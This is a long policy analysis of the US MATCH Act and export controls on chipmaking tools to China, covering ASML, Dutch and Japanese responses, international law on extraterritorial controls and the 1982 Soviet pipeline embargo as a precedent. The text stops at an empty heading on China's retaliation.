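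The bargain over rare earths is poor evidence of bad faith, because arms makers need these metals and a government could reasonably treat their supply as a security interest. Teter's first point is stronger, but it applies less to chipmaking tools. Teter expects international law to defer to controls on specific items that a government has identified as dangerous, even when those controls apply to many buyers, and both December 2024 rules list the machines they cover.

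The MATCH Act would be harder to defend because it reaches beyond listed tools. A tribunal that suspected a trade motive could also cite complaints by the bill's supporters about lost American sales, and the clauses in the House text that protect American toolmakers.

### The pipeline dispute of 1982

European governments have won a dispute like this before. In June 1982 the Reagan administration extended its controls on oil and gas equipment for the Soviet Union to American-owned companies abroad and to foreign products made with certain American technical data. The European Community replied in August that the measures violated its members' sovereignty. It argued that no known rule let a state claim authority over people because of goods or technology they held abroad. Talks led to an agreement on Western trade with the Soviet Union, and Reagan lifted the controls that November.

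Voetelink thinks the United States weakened its legal position in 1982 by citing foreign policy instead of national security, and notes that its recent rules all cite security. But supporters of pressure can also cite 1982 in their favour, because the talks that produced the agreement began only after Washington imposed the controls.

Allies protested little when Commerce expanded the direct product rule between 2020 and 2022, and Voetelink warned that others could mistake this for acceptance. The Dutch letters put an objection on record, so they have some legal value even if Congress ignores them.

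### The American reply

The main world trade agreement, GATT, prohibits most restrictions on exports but lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The United States maintains that no international body should review that judgement. In 2019 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia gave governments wide freedom to define their security interests but held that they must do so in good faith. The exception can excuse a breach of trade rules, but it does not give a state authority over a foreign sale, for which Washington still needs the protective principle.

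American officials can also argue that a country may set terms for the use of its own technology, and that foreign companies that dislike the terms can buy elsewhere. The 1959 rule came close to fitting this argument, because it covered technology whose recipients normally gave a written assurance about where it would go. The argument is weaker for the scanner, because the Taiwanese fab may have bought its American equipment years before Commerce wrote the rule, and ASML only bought the chips and made no promise to the United States.

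Washington has a stronger option than the direct product rule, because it has clear territorial authority to stop Cymer's light sources from leaving the United States. ASML would remain exposed to this pressure even if the Dutch won the extraterritoriality argument completely.

### Why companies rarely go to court

The Netherlands could not take the United States to the International Court of Justice without American consent, because Washington withdrew from the court's compulsory jurisdiction after Nicaragua sued it in the 1980s. The WTO can hear a case without consent, but a losing government can suspend the ruling indefinitely by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges because the United States blocks appointments.

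American courts offer little more help. Sovereign immunity prevents a foreign state from suing the US government, and the statute that adopted the WTO agreements bars private parties from suing over violations. A company could argue that Commerce has exceeded the powers Congress gave it, but a federal appeals court has compared such claims to a "Hail Mary" pass, a desperate long throw in American football. The same court read the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 very broadly in a case about additions to the Entity List.

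The best argument in an American court may be that judges should read an ambiguous statute consistently with international law. The 2018 Act covers items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", and Teter argues that this wording does not let Commerce enlarge that jurisdiction. The MATCH Act would weaken this argument, because Congress can override international law if it does so clearly.

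A company can also ask a court to review a penalty, but it would first have to risk being penalised. Seagate settled rather than go to court. ASML has even less reason to sue while it is exempt from the licence requirement, and it presumably wants to avoid a dispute with the department that licenses its American parts.

### Why enforcement needs allied officials

Suppose Commerce suspects that an ASML scanner licensed for a 28 nm fab has moved to an advanced one. The Dutch government has the licence application and the customs records of the export. It can question ASML under Dutch law and attach conditions to its next licence. Commerce can ask ASML for its records, and the company has strong reasons to comply, but American inspectors cannot search its offices in Veldhoven without Dutch consent. The two governments could best check a claim like Lutnick's June accusation together.

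Dutch officials could weaken an American rule simply by giving its enforcement a low priority. A rough calculation shows how much this might matter:

share of unwanted sales stopped = share the rule covers × share of covered sales that officials stop.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agreed rule covers 80% of the sales Washington wants to prevent, and allied officials stop 95% of those, or 76% of the total. An imposed rule that covers every sale would prevent more only if officials could stop over 76% of them without willing allied help. An imposed rule would probably work better for new immersion scanners, which are easy to track, than for spare parts and used machines.

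### Which allies have the legal powers

Willing allies can enforce only the controls that their laws allow. CSIS compared those laws in a 2025 survey.

| Type of control | United States | Netherlands and Germany | Japan | South Korea and Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed goods | Yes | Yes, including national lists | Yes, including national lists | Yes, including national lists |
| Named firms | Entity List | No, except through sanctions | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | Yes, but narrower than the Entity List |
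| Unlisted goods for a particular use | Includes advanced chipmaking | Weapons and military uses, possibly more under EU law | Weapons and military uses | Weapons and military uses |
| Services | Includes advanced chipmaking | Weapons of mass destruction only | Weapons of mass destruction only | Weapons of mass destruction only, though other laws restrict some chip work |
| Goods made abroad | Direct product rule | No meaningful equivalent | No meaningful equivalent | No meaningful equivalent |

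All these allies can restrict exports of a machine by adding it to a national control list, as the Dutch and Japanese did, but most would struggle to match American controls on named chipmakers.

The United States and its allies differ over services partly because they interpret similar legal powers differently. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department decided that helping China make advanced chips could amount to supporting weapons of mass destruction, which brought that help under an existing power. Allied governments do not read their own powers that way. Some might be able to restrict servicing by changing their interpretation, though their courts might not accept it. South Korea and Taiwan instead use laws outside their export control systems to limit some chip work in China.

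Besides legal powers, allies need the will to use controls and the capacity to enforce them. CSIS does not settle whether the Dutch and Japanese hesitated because they lacked the will or because American diplomacy was poor. In either case, the MATCH Act would put pressure on allies, but it would not train customs officers or give the Dutch government its own Entity List.

### Whether consent is too slow and too weak

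Critics of the Dutch position can point to the slow Wassenaar process and to the smaller 2023 deal, which gave Chinese fabs time to stockpile and still produced weaker controls than the American ones.

Governments can agree on controls without unanimity among 42 countries, and they can act quickly once they have decided. The Dutch brought the NXT:1980i under control with one day's notice. Japan's rule had covered machines of that class more than a year earlier, so the two governments had not settled on the weaker of their positions. But Japan's stricter rule made little practical difference, because China could still buy the NXT:1980i from ASML. What was available depended on the more lenient government.

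The best evidence for relying on agreement between governments is that the Dutch government kept ASML's EUV machines out of China when American law could not. No later control has denied China a more important tool. But the Dutch were under American pressure even then, and they had less to lose because ASML had not yet built up an EUV business in China.

Agreement between governments has achieved much less on servicing, even though the Dutch government could hinder much of that work under its existing rules. If it offered to refuse licences for the parts and software that ASML needs to service machines in advanced Chinese fabs, Congress would have a more specific reason to leave the decision to the Dutch than their membership of Pax Silica provided.

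## The case that tighter tool controls defeat their own purpose

The Dutch government and the MATCH Act's sponsors disagree mainly about who should restrict tool sales to China. ASML's managers and the Chinese government object to further restrictions, whoever imposes them. They argue mainly that a ban would speed the progress of the Chinese toolmakers that now trail ASML.

ASML and Beijing have obvious interests, since ASML wants to keep a large market and Beijing wants the machines. American toolmakers have mixed interests, because the bill would stop Dutch and Japanese rivals from supplying fabs that American firms cannot supply, but it would also tighten the controls on American tools.

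These interests do not make the arguments wrong. ASML may well believe its warning, since a stronger Chinese rival would take its customers. A commentary in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026) calls the American policy a "self-defeating trap". Beijing's position is harder to explain, because Chinese officials would have little reason to protest if they were sure that tighter controls would help their toolmakers more than they hurt their fabs. Perhaps they expect the harm to come first and the benefit years later.

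### What ASML earns in China

China accounted for nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to a POLITICO figure that Stanciuc cites. In July 2026 ASML (2026) told investors to expect about 20% for the year, on total sales of €43–45 billion. That is roughly €9 billion, the same as the yearly average of the €27 billion ASML earned from China over three years, so the share fell mainly because sales elsewhere grew.

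ASML had expected its Chinese sales to fall significantly in 2026. heise's *Lithography systems* reports that ASML explained that it had "underserved" Chinese customers before 2022 and had since been working through their orders. By July, ASML was reporting extra demand from Chinese makers of logic chips, mostly to serve their home market.

JPMorgan estimates that the MATCH Act could leave ASML's 2028 revenue about 10% lower than planned (Nieuws.nl, *Analisten*, 2026). Earnings per share could fall by roughly 12% (Pascoe, *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*, 2026). In the bank's worst case, ASML would lose half its revenue from servicing immersion machines in China and about a third of Chinese demand for some new equipment. Some press accounts call this equipment advanced and others call it less advanced. They may mean the same machines, since immersion scanners are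 the best that China can buy but less advanced than EUV.

A 10% loss is about half of China's current share of ASML's sales, so JPMorgan does not seem to expect ASML to lose the whole Chinese market. Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, told parliament that ASML might lose all of it. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives a similarly wide range of possible losses, from $1–1.5 billion in servicing revenue to $9 billion in total sales. The size of the loss would depend largely on whether American officials put ASML's simpler dry DUV machines on the list of chokepoint tools.

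### A ban gives Chinese toolmakers a customer

A new chipmaking tool rarely works well at first, and its maker finds the faults by running it in a working fab. But a fab manager who can buy a proven foreign machine has little reason to risk wafers on an untested one. When an export ban blocks the foreign machine, the Chinese toolmaker gets an order, learns from each failure and builds a better second model.

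ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). Christophe Fouquet, the chief executive, repeated the warning in November. Dassen also said the Act could lead Chinese firms to illegally copy Western technology sooner (Nieuws.nl, 2026, *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod*). Other critics expect Chinese chipmakers to take apart scanners that ASML can no longer service. They could already do this, since the scanners are in China, but they would have less to lose once servicing ended. Even so, a fab that is short of machines would lose production by dismantling one.

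The argument holds only if Chinese fabs respond to a ban by buying Chinese tools, rather than relying on stockpiles or cutting output, and if Chinese toolmakers would not have won those orders anyway. If both are true, Chinese toolmakers' sales should rise faster after a ban in the tool classes it covers than in similar classes that foreign firms can still supply, and fabs should reorder the Chinese machines for volume production. If sales rose equally in both groups, Beijing's industrial policy would be the more likely cause.

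Supporters of the bill reply that China will pursue self-sufficiency regardless of what it can buy abroad. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, told the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* that he expects China to use ASML's scanners to develop domestic suppliers that eventually displace the company, IO+ reports. He is probably right about Beijing's aim, but fabs also have to make chips that work, and without a ban many would keep choosing the better foreign machine.

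Zhang quotes a Chinese industry figure, Xiang Ligang, who expects Chinese lithography to become gradually more competitive between 2028 and 2030. His forecast does not depend on the MATCH Act passing, so it supports Moolenaar's case at least as well as ASML's.

Even a ban that speeds up Chinese toolmakers can leave China with fewer machines for years. Suppose Chinese fabs would buy 40 foreign immersion scanners a year, and Chinese firms could make their own replacements from 2036 if sales continued, but from 2032 under a ban. A ban that began in 2027 would deny China 200 scanners over five years. But from 2032 to 2036, the allies would lose the power to cut off supply, because Chinese fabs would no longer need foreign scanners.

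Someone who expects the next five years of AI development to be decisive would accept that trade, but someone who wants to keep the threat of a cutoff for a later crisis might not. The dates are invented, and changing them can change the answer. If the ban brought Chinese-made scanners forward to 2028, it would deny China only 40 machines and give up eight years of leverage.

### Lost sales could mean less research

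Toolmakers fund research from their sales, so losing sales in China could slow the research that keeps allied firms ahead. Zhou Mi, a Chinese trade researcher, makes a similar argument in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. He says further restrictions could force ASML to scale back its overseas operations and make it less competitive.

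ASML's *Q2 2026 financial results* (2026) report research costs of €1.3 billion for the quarter, about 14% of sales. At that rate, the company would spend €5.2 billion a year on research. If research spending fell in line with revenue, the 10% revenue loss that JPMorgan estimates would cut it by about €520 million a year.

ASML could easily avoid such a cut at present. It made a net profit of €5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026). KSL's *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools* reports that its EUV systems for 2027 are nearly sold out. China cannot buy EUV systems, but ASML is also considering raising its immersion capacity by 30% in both 2027 and 2028, which suggests that other customers would take many of the scanners refused to Chinese fabs. This supports CNAS's reply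 to the argument.

Servicing revenue is harder to replace because ASML cannot move the installed machines to another country. Servicing and upgrades brought in €3.3 billion worldwide in the third quarter, more than a quarter of sales. Even so, JPMorgan kept its "overweight" rating on ASML's shares, according to CFi.CN's *摩根大通警示：Match Act或致ASML2028营收降10%* (2026).

The argument would be shown true only if a toolmaker that lost Chinese revenue then cut research or delayed new models by more than its other markets could explain. ASML's record results in 2026 do not test this, because its Chinese revenue in euros has hardly fallen. The argument would be stronger in a slump, or for a smaller firm without an AI boom to offset the loss.

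### Restrictions on eleven-year-old machines

Dassen complains that Washington now wants to restrict eleven-year-old technology. Chinese commentators allege a commercial motive, which Dassen does not. People's Daily Online points out that the part of the bill extending American controls to allies is headed "Leveling the Playing Field", and asks what is fair about imposing American rules on other countries.

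The charge is that older tools add little to China's military or AI capacity and that American firms would gain from the ban. If both claims were true, the restrictions would mostly cover tools that American firms also make, whether or not those tools help produce AI chips, and American firms would get the lost orders.

That does not fit lithography, the bill's main target. No American company makes immersion scanners, so none would gain ASML's customers. In etching and deposition, where American firms compete with Tokyo Electron, the bill would restrict both. American firms would gain relative to their rivals without necessarily selling more. The best evidence of a commercial motive is the sponsors' complaints about lost American sales and the House clauses that protect American toolmakers' technological lead.

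Supporters of tighter controls have a stronger answer on the age of the machines, because a scanner's age matters little if it can still print a 7 nm chip. Huawei's Ascend AI chips are made with DUV machines, according to IO+, though at higher cost and with more defects. FDD Action calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain."

The bill is easier to criticise for its breadth, because its countrywide controls would also stop sales to fabs that make only ordinary chips. Supporters justify this breadth by saying that machines may be moved after delivery. That is a security concern, but its strength depends on how often machines are moved, which outsiders can rarely check.

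### American chips still on sale in China

Sjoerdsma complained to the Dutch parliament in November, Ma reports, that Washington was asking allies for stricter rules even though it still allowed sales of some advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers. He thought the two policies did not fit together. Dassen said in October that China already imports considerable numbers of 3 and 4 nm chips. Those chips are more advanced than anything a Chinese fab is known to make in volume on immersion machines.

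IO+ gives the example of Nvidia, the American chip designer, which the US government allowed to sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. The payment strengthens the complaint because it suggests that the government treated the sales partly as a source of income.

As a complaint about fairness, this argument holds if the chips Washington approves for export add about as much to China's computing power as the tools it wants allies to withhold would. Officials could compare the two using licence records and estimates of fab output. Dassen's version, which is about whether the controls work at all, holds only if Chinese AI companies can import so many chips that they hardly need domestic ones.

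A supporter of the bill can reply that selling chips differs from selling the scanners that print them. Washington can stop chip sales next year, and the chips already in China will gradually become obsolete, but a scanner can print new chips for many years. This is a fair answer on security, but it does little for the Dutch, who would still give up sales to China while Nvidia kept selling there.

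CNAS concedes the point, and Washington has begun to tighten its own chip controls. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on remote access to advanced chips, which China's foreign ministry called "typical economic coercion". The proposed AI Overwatch Act would also restrict chip sales. Passing it along with the MATCH Act would remove most of the grounds for the Dutch complaint, but passing the MATCH Act alone would strengthen the complaint.

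Some researchers doubt that any control on hardware can hold back Chinese AI. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) examined the published code of Hunyuan-Large, a language model from China's Tencent. Tencent had trained the model on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that American rules then allowed, using software techniques that save memory and spread work efficiently across many processors. The paper concludes that better software had eroded the advantage the controls were supposed to protect.

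The study concerns AI chips, not chipmaking tools, and Tencent still relied on an American-designed chip that it could buy legally. Tencent's success could therefore justify a stricter limit as easily as no limit. The same software also helps companies with better chips, so it does not by itself close Tencent's gap with them.

### Where the three positions part

The MATCH Act's sponsors, the European governments and the opponents of any further controls disagree on whether pressure makes allies comply for long. The sponsors expect allies to align once refusing harms them more than agreeing. The Dutch government expects countries to enforce controls better when they have chosen them, and People's Daily Online predicts that Washington will alienate its allies. An ally could also comply formally while its companies redesigned their machines to avoid American parts.

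They also disagree about whether controls delay Chinese chipmaking more than they help Chinese toolmakers. The Dutch government is closer to Washington than to ASML on this question, since it has kept EUV machines out of China for seven years and evidently thinks that worthwhile. But Prime Minister Jetten also wants to protect a technology that both the Americans and the Chinese depend on Europe for, and he would lose that advantage if a ban produced a capable Chinese rival. The answer may differ by tool. A ban on a machine that China cannot yet build could cause a long delay, while a ban on an etcher might mostly shift sales to Naura or AMEC.

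It is unclear whether the method used in the ASML dispute would work for other goods with few suppliers. Washington's power over ASML depends on the company's many American ties. A supplier without such ties could ignore an American deadline, and its government would impose controls only if it had its own reasons to.

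## How allies, toolmakers and China respond to pressure

Allies have sometimes, but not always, given way when Washington asked them to stop trading with an adversary. During the Kennedy administration, the United States pressed West Germany to cancel contracts to sell wide steel pipe to the Soviet Union, and the West German parliament narrowly went along. Twenty years later, the Reagan administration tried to stop another Soviet pipeline, using a legal claim much like today's direct product rule, and four allied governments defied it. The Netherlands and Japan have accepted much of what Washington wanted on chipmaking tools. Whether they would accept more under the MATCH Act depends on why they complied before and what they and their toolmakers could do instead.

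### When threats against allies work

The political scientist Lisa Martin, in *Coercive cooperation*, argues that joint sanctions often begin with coercion among the countries that impose them. One government cares more than the rest and brings the others in through persuasion, threats and promises. The others have a reason to free ride, keeping their trade while the leader bears the losses. Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, concludes that threats and side payments overcome this only if the partners believe them. A government can make them credible by adopting sanctions that hurt its own economy, or by committing itself through an international institution, because backing down would then embarrass it.

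In 99 sanctions cases since 1945, Martin found that costly measures went together with high levels of cooperation. The link may partly run the other way, since a government will accept higher costs in a case so compelling that its allies would have joined anyway. Still, the American approach of October 2022 fits the theory well, because Washington restricted its own toolmakers before asking allies to follow. Washington weakened the signal this sent when it later approved AI chip sales to China.

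*The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) argues that a government that expects many future disputes with the country threatening it will resist even when resisting does it serious harm, because giving in now would weaken its position next time. An ally expects fewer such disputes, so it concedes more. Drezner also predicts that a government will threaten an ally only if a breakdown would hurt the ally much more than the government making the threat. Successful threats between allies should therefore be rare and mostly quiet.

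Drezner finds that foreign companies often give in to American sanctions laws that apply to them, because the American market matters more to them than the sanctioned country's. But their governments then see the laws as an attack on their sovereignty, and Washington tends to back down once it is in a costly trade dispute with an ally. Drezner doubts that Congress can solve this by making sanctions mandatory, since officials still judge whether a country has complied and can usually waive the penalty. The MATCH Act would allow only one short waiver, but officials would still decide whether an ally's policy had the same practical effect as the American one.

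An ally's choice can be written as a simple inequality. It complies if

C < p × P + G,

where C is the cost of complying, P is the penalty for refusing, p is the probability that Washington imposes it, and G is the value of the good relations that a refusal would put at risk.

Suppose that complying costs 80 units, the penalty is 100, the probability is 60% and good relations are worth 30. Refusing then costs 60 + 30 = 90, so the ally complies, though not by much. Several things could reverse the decision later:

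- Washington grants an exemption and the ally comes to think the probability is only 40%. Refusing now costs 70.
- A public threat sours relations so badly that the ally has only 10 left to lose. Refusing again costs 70.
- The ally expects each concession to bring another demand, and counts that as a further 20. Complying now costs 100.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a threat can produce a new regulation without lasting compliance. The ally's officials can let enforcement weaken once the threat recedes. Compliance based on a shared security concern lasts longer, because the concern lowers C itself.

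Washington may have more success threatening to withdraw a benefit than imposing a new penalty. *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, a statistical study of American aid, finds that the more aid a threatened state receives, the more likely it is to give in before sanctions begin. The Netherlands and Japan do not depend on American aid, but Washington could similarly threaten to end their exemption from American licensing.

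Allied support does not guarantee that sanctions succeed. Drezner later reported that repeated statistical tests found either no link or a negative one between international cooperation and the success of sanctions. But that research concerns attempts to change a government's behaviour. Tool controls are meant to deny China machines, which a single supplier outside the arrangement can provide, so cooperation should matter more here.

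### The pipeline embargo of 1982

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was building a 3,000-mile pipeline to carry 40 billion cubic metres of Siberian gas a year to Western Europe, which would triple Soviet gas exports to the region. Hardt and Gold (1982) explain in *Soviet Gas Pipeline*, a briefing for Congress, that the Europeans wanted to rely less on OPEC oil and that their struggling engineering firms needed the orders. The Reagan administration feared that Moscow could threaten to cut off the gas in a crisis and would spend the revenue from it on Western technology.

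After Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981, Reagan banned American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The ban blocked General Electric from exporting $175 million worth of rotors and other parts for compressor stations, which push gas through pipelines. British, Italian and West German firms had contracts to build the stations around those parts. But a French company, Alsthom-Atlantique, could make the same rotors under licence from General Electric, so a ban on American sales alone left another possible source.

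Reagan tried to close the gap on 18 June 1982 by extending the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that used American licences. In his statement (Reagan Library, 1982), he gave reconciliation in Poland as the objective and did not mention the pipeline.

According to the formal protest of the European Community (1982), the new rule covered American machinery and parts already abroad, and anything sold by a company Americans owned or controlled, even if the goods contained no American technology. It also covered foreign products made directly from American technical data, or in plants based on such data. The United States claimed authority over these products if the foreign firm had given a written assurance when it received the data, had agreed to follow American export rules, or paid royalties to someone under American jurisdiction. The royalty test applied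 however long ago the data had left the United States.

Washington had some contractual basis for applying its export rules abroad. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), it had required American companies since the early 1950s to include a clause in overseas sales and licences that bound the foreign partner to American rules on resale. The European Community replied that private contracts could not give a government powers that international law denied it.

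The European governments then ordered their companies to deliver. France did so on 22 July, and Italy announced two days later that its firms would honour their contracts. In early August Britain used its 1980 Protection of Trading Interests Act to give the same instruction to four companies, including the turbine maker John Brown. West Germany's chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, said his country would stick to its agreements.

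Dresser France's American parent, Dresser Industries of Dallas, told it to stop work on compressors for the pipeline, but the French government requisitioned its services under a 1959 law and told it to fulfil the contract. A freighter left Le Havre in late August with three of the compressors, and the US Commerce Department cut Dresser France off from American goods, services and technology.

| Company | What it shipped | American penalty |
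|---|---|---|
| Dresser France and Creusot-Loire (France) | Three compressors | All American goods, services and technology |
| Nuovo Pignone (Italy) | Two compressors | American oil and gas equipment and technology only |
| John Brown and three subsidiaries (Britain) | Six turbines | American oil and gas equipment and technology only |
| AEG-Kanis, Mannesmann Anlagenbau and two subsidiaries (West Germany) | Two of 47 turbines | Limited sanctions |

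Washington softened its penalties within days. On 31 August four senior officials advised Reagan to limit them to oil and gas equipment, and the companies that shipped later faced only these narrower penalties. Martin notes that American firms were meanwhile lobbying Congress against the controls. Their lobbying made a wider trade war less likely and the threat of one less credible.

The embargo did little to stop the pipeline. Administration officials expected a delay of up to two years, but Edward Hewett, an economist at the Brookings Institution, told a Senate subcommittee that a significant delay was unlikely because the Soviets could combine European turbines with their own. By September the Soviet Union reported that a Leningrad factory had assembled its first 25-megawatt turbine, the class of machine the embargo was meant to deny it. Gas began to reach France through the new line in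 early 1984.

Reagan told the British prime minister on 12 November 1982 that he was ending the sanctions (*Reagan letter to Thatcher*). He announced the next day that the allies had agreed to sign no new Soviet gas contracts while they studied alternatives, to strengthen controls on strategic goods, and to coordinate export credit. France immediately said it was not party to any such agreement. In December the governments settled the details of a programme of studies and talks in NATO and other bodies, according to the CIA's *SIG-IEP Review of Public Information Strategy for East-West Economic Work Program*.

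American officials presented the withdrawal of the sanctions as a show of confidence in collective action. George Shultz, the secretary of state, told colleagues beforehand that the talks had let the allies feel they were not negotiating under duress, partly because the two sides had avoided discussing the sanctions. The pressure may have helped bring about the talks, but the Europeans kept the contracts that Washington had wanted them to break and made promises about future ones.

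### How far the pipeline resembles ASML's scanners

ChinaTalk argues that comparing the MATCH Act to the June 1982 order exaggerates the bill's danger. Washington consulted little before that order, but it has negotiated over chipmaking tools for years, and the bill would allow several more months for talks. The Europeans also saw Soviet gas as vital to their energy security, whereas ChinaTalk thinks sales to China matter mainly to particular companies.

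The difference in warning is real, but the claim about interests is too simple, because the Dutch government regards ASML's position as a national interest. Still, no Dutch city would lose its heating if ASML stopped servicing machines at SMIC, so the government would probably accept less harm in order to resist pressure.

ChinaTalk also says that the Dutch and Japanese have implicitly accepted the direct product rule, because they let Washington use it against smuggling through other countries. The Dutch objections of 2026 make that view harder to maintain.

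ASML depends more on the United States than the British turbine maker John Brown did in 1982. At that time a French firm could make the critical rotor, and the Soviet Union could build a workable turbine. ASML needs American light sources, and China cannot yet make immersion scanners in volume. Washington therefore has more leverage over ASML than it had over John Brown.

In other respects, the United States has less leverage over ASML than it had over John Brown in 1982. It could lose John Brown's turbines without much trouble, but the chipmakers building its AI processors depend on ASML. American officials narrowed their 1982 penalties after about a week, even though American industry had much less at stake. They would have at least as much reason to narrow penalties again.

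The MATCH Act would ban servicing, which could disrupt any contracts ASML has to maintain scanners already in China. The 1982 rule likewise interfered with contracts that companies had signed lawfully before it existed, and this was one of the features that most angered the Europeans.

The United States had once faced much less resistance. The National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* explains that Western Europe and Japan accepted American controls on resale after 1949 because the United States was the only source of many advanced products and they depended on it for reconstruction aid and defence. By 1982 they had rebuilt their industries, and the same kind of claim met open defiance. If this history is a guide, allies comply for about as long as they depend on the United States.

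### Why the Dutch and Japanese went along

The allied rules came within months of the American controls of October 2022 and the exemptions of December 2024, which is consistent with the allies responding to American threats.

However, the threat of the direct product rule cannot explain the most important Dutch decision, to keep ASML's EUV machines out of China, because American officials had found no legal way to block the sale in 2019. The Americans had other means of pressure, but the Dutch have kept the machines out ever since, under four cabinets, which suggests that they agreed with the aim.

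Shared concern also helps explain why Japan's first rule was stricter than the Dutch one on older immersion scanners, though Japanese firms had few sales of these scanners to lose.

Side payments are the hardest explanation to test. The main benefit the allies received was exemption from an American rule. This amounts to a promise not to carry out a threat, which is a side payment only in a loose sense. ASML and Nikon benefited more clearly when the United States added their Chinese competitor SMEE to the Entity List in December 2022, but no public document shows that Washington offered this as part of a bargain.

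The pattern fits the inequality best if the cost of complying strongly influenced what the allies accepted. The Dutch gave up EUV sales to China before ASML had built an EUV business there, and they apparently kept approving sales of the NXT:1980i to ordinary fabs. Neither ally accepted a general ban on servicing, which would have cost much more.

ASML still earned €27 billion in China over three years under these controls. So the record shows that allies will comply for a long time with demands that cost their toolmakers little, but not that they would keep complying if their toolmakers lost a large part of their Chinese business.

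### South Korea, Taiwan and others outside the exemption

South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not among the 33 countries exempt from the December 2024 tool rule. Companies there need an American licence to ship a covered tool to China unless their governments adopt equivalent controls.

| Exporting country | Exempt from the tool rule | Member of the Wassenaar Arrangement | Main link to chipmaking tools |
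|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, Japan | Yes | Yes | Large national toolmakers |
| South Korea | No | Yes | Smaller toolmakers; Samsung and SK Hynix own fabs in China |
| Taiwan | No | No | Parts and smaller tools; TSMC owns fabs in China |
| Singapore, Malaysia | No | No | Factories of American toolmakers |
| Israel | No | No | Inspection and measurement firms such as Nova and Camtek |

Commerce gave membership of export control regimes as one reason for the exemptions. That could explain why Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel were left out, but not why South Korea was, because it belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement and can put unlisted goods under national control. The exemptions also cannot simply be a reward for matching American tool controls, because some of the 33 exempt countries, such as Iceland, have no comparable toolmaking industry.

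Bargaining power seems to explain the extremes better. ASML and Tokyo Electron supply machines that American chipmakers need, and the Dutch and Japanese governments could retaliate or stop cooperating. South Korea's toolmakers matter less to American fabs. Its chipmakers are also vulnerable to American pressure, because Samsung and SK Hynix need American permission to keep equipping their plants in China. In August 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the standing permission that had let them do so without individual licences.

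In Singapore and Malaysia, Washington needed the rule more to control American companies' factories than to coerce the local governments. Lam Research has a large factory in Penang, and Applied Materials manufactures in Singapore. Without the rule, an American toolmaker might have supplied China from a plant in Southeast Asia instead of one in California.

If excluding countries from the exemption pushed them to align, these five would be expected to have adopted stronger controls to earn it. Taiwan did something close to that in June 2025, when it added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers. America's other partners generally lack such controls.

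The case for coercion is weak even there. Taiwan has its own reasons to fear Chinese military power, and it had also just been embarrassed when TSMC-made chips turned up in Huawei's AI processors. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips, which addresses smuggling rather than tool sales. The comparison would be more useful if Commerce published which countries applied for the exemption and what they changed.

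### Designing out American parts

A toolmaker could respond to American pressure by removing American parts from its machines. ASML depends most obviously on Cymer's light sources, but it also makes scanner modules in Connecticut and develops software in California. Tokyo Electron relies on suppliers for power units, gas-flow controllers and vacuum components. It probably has more substitutes than ASML, because these parts are made by Japanese firms such as Horiba and Daihen as well as American firms such as MKS and Advanced Energy.

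Some of ASML's parts have substitutes too. ChinaTalk names Japan's Gigaphoton as another supplier of the lasers that immersion scanners use. ASML would have to test a different laser with each scanner model and persuade customers to accept it, which would probably take a year or more. Replacing the EUV light source would take much longer, because ASML developed it with Cymer over many years and no other company sells one that chipmakers use in volume production.

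In the hypothetical $60 million scanner described earlier, buying the laser from Gigaphoton would cut the American share from 15% to 5%, and replacing the other controlled American parts would cut it to zero.

But the scanner would still contain chips, and Allen and Goldston (2025) conclude in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* that the December 2024 rule effectively treats all chips on earth as American in origin. Suppliers outside China seem unlikely to build a production chain without American machines for the few chips that scanners need. China might eventually build one as it tries to do without American tools, but ASML could hardly rely on it without alarming its other customers.

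Replacing American parts would still weaken Washington's leverage. American officials can stop a Cymer laser at the border, but if ASML used a Japanese laser instead, they could only fine or blacklist the company. ASML would also lose less under a denial order, and the Dutch government might therefore have less to lose by refusing American demands.

ASML has little reason to remove American parts from its machines now. It owns Cymer, an American light-source maker, and it would still need a Dutch licence to ship the redesigned machines. The redesign would open the Chinese market only if the Dutch government wanted to approve sales that Washington opposed. Neither ASML nor Tokyo Electron has announced a tool free of American technology, though a company developing one would have good reasons to keep quiet.

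Firms do design out American parts when the reward is large enough, as the satellite industry shows. In 1999 the United States began to treat commercial satellites as munitions, which made it almost impossible for China to launch any that contained American parts. The European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space responded by selling satellites that it advertised as free of those parts, and Chinese rockets launched several. In 2013 the American government reached an $8 million settlement with Aeroflex, a supplier whose controlled American components had ended up in such satellites, and Thales Alenia dropped the product line. The redesign had succeeded commercially for years, although it never removed American parts as completely as the company believed.

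A ban on servicing could fail even if toolmakers obeyed it. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China, some through subcontractors. If the companies withdrew, Chinese fabs could keep much of the expertise by offering these engineers higher pay to stay. Original spare parts and specialists sent from the Netherlands would be harder to replace.

### China's retaliation

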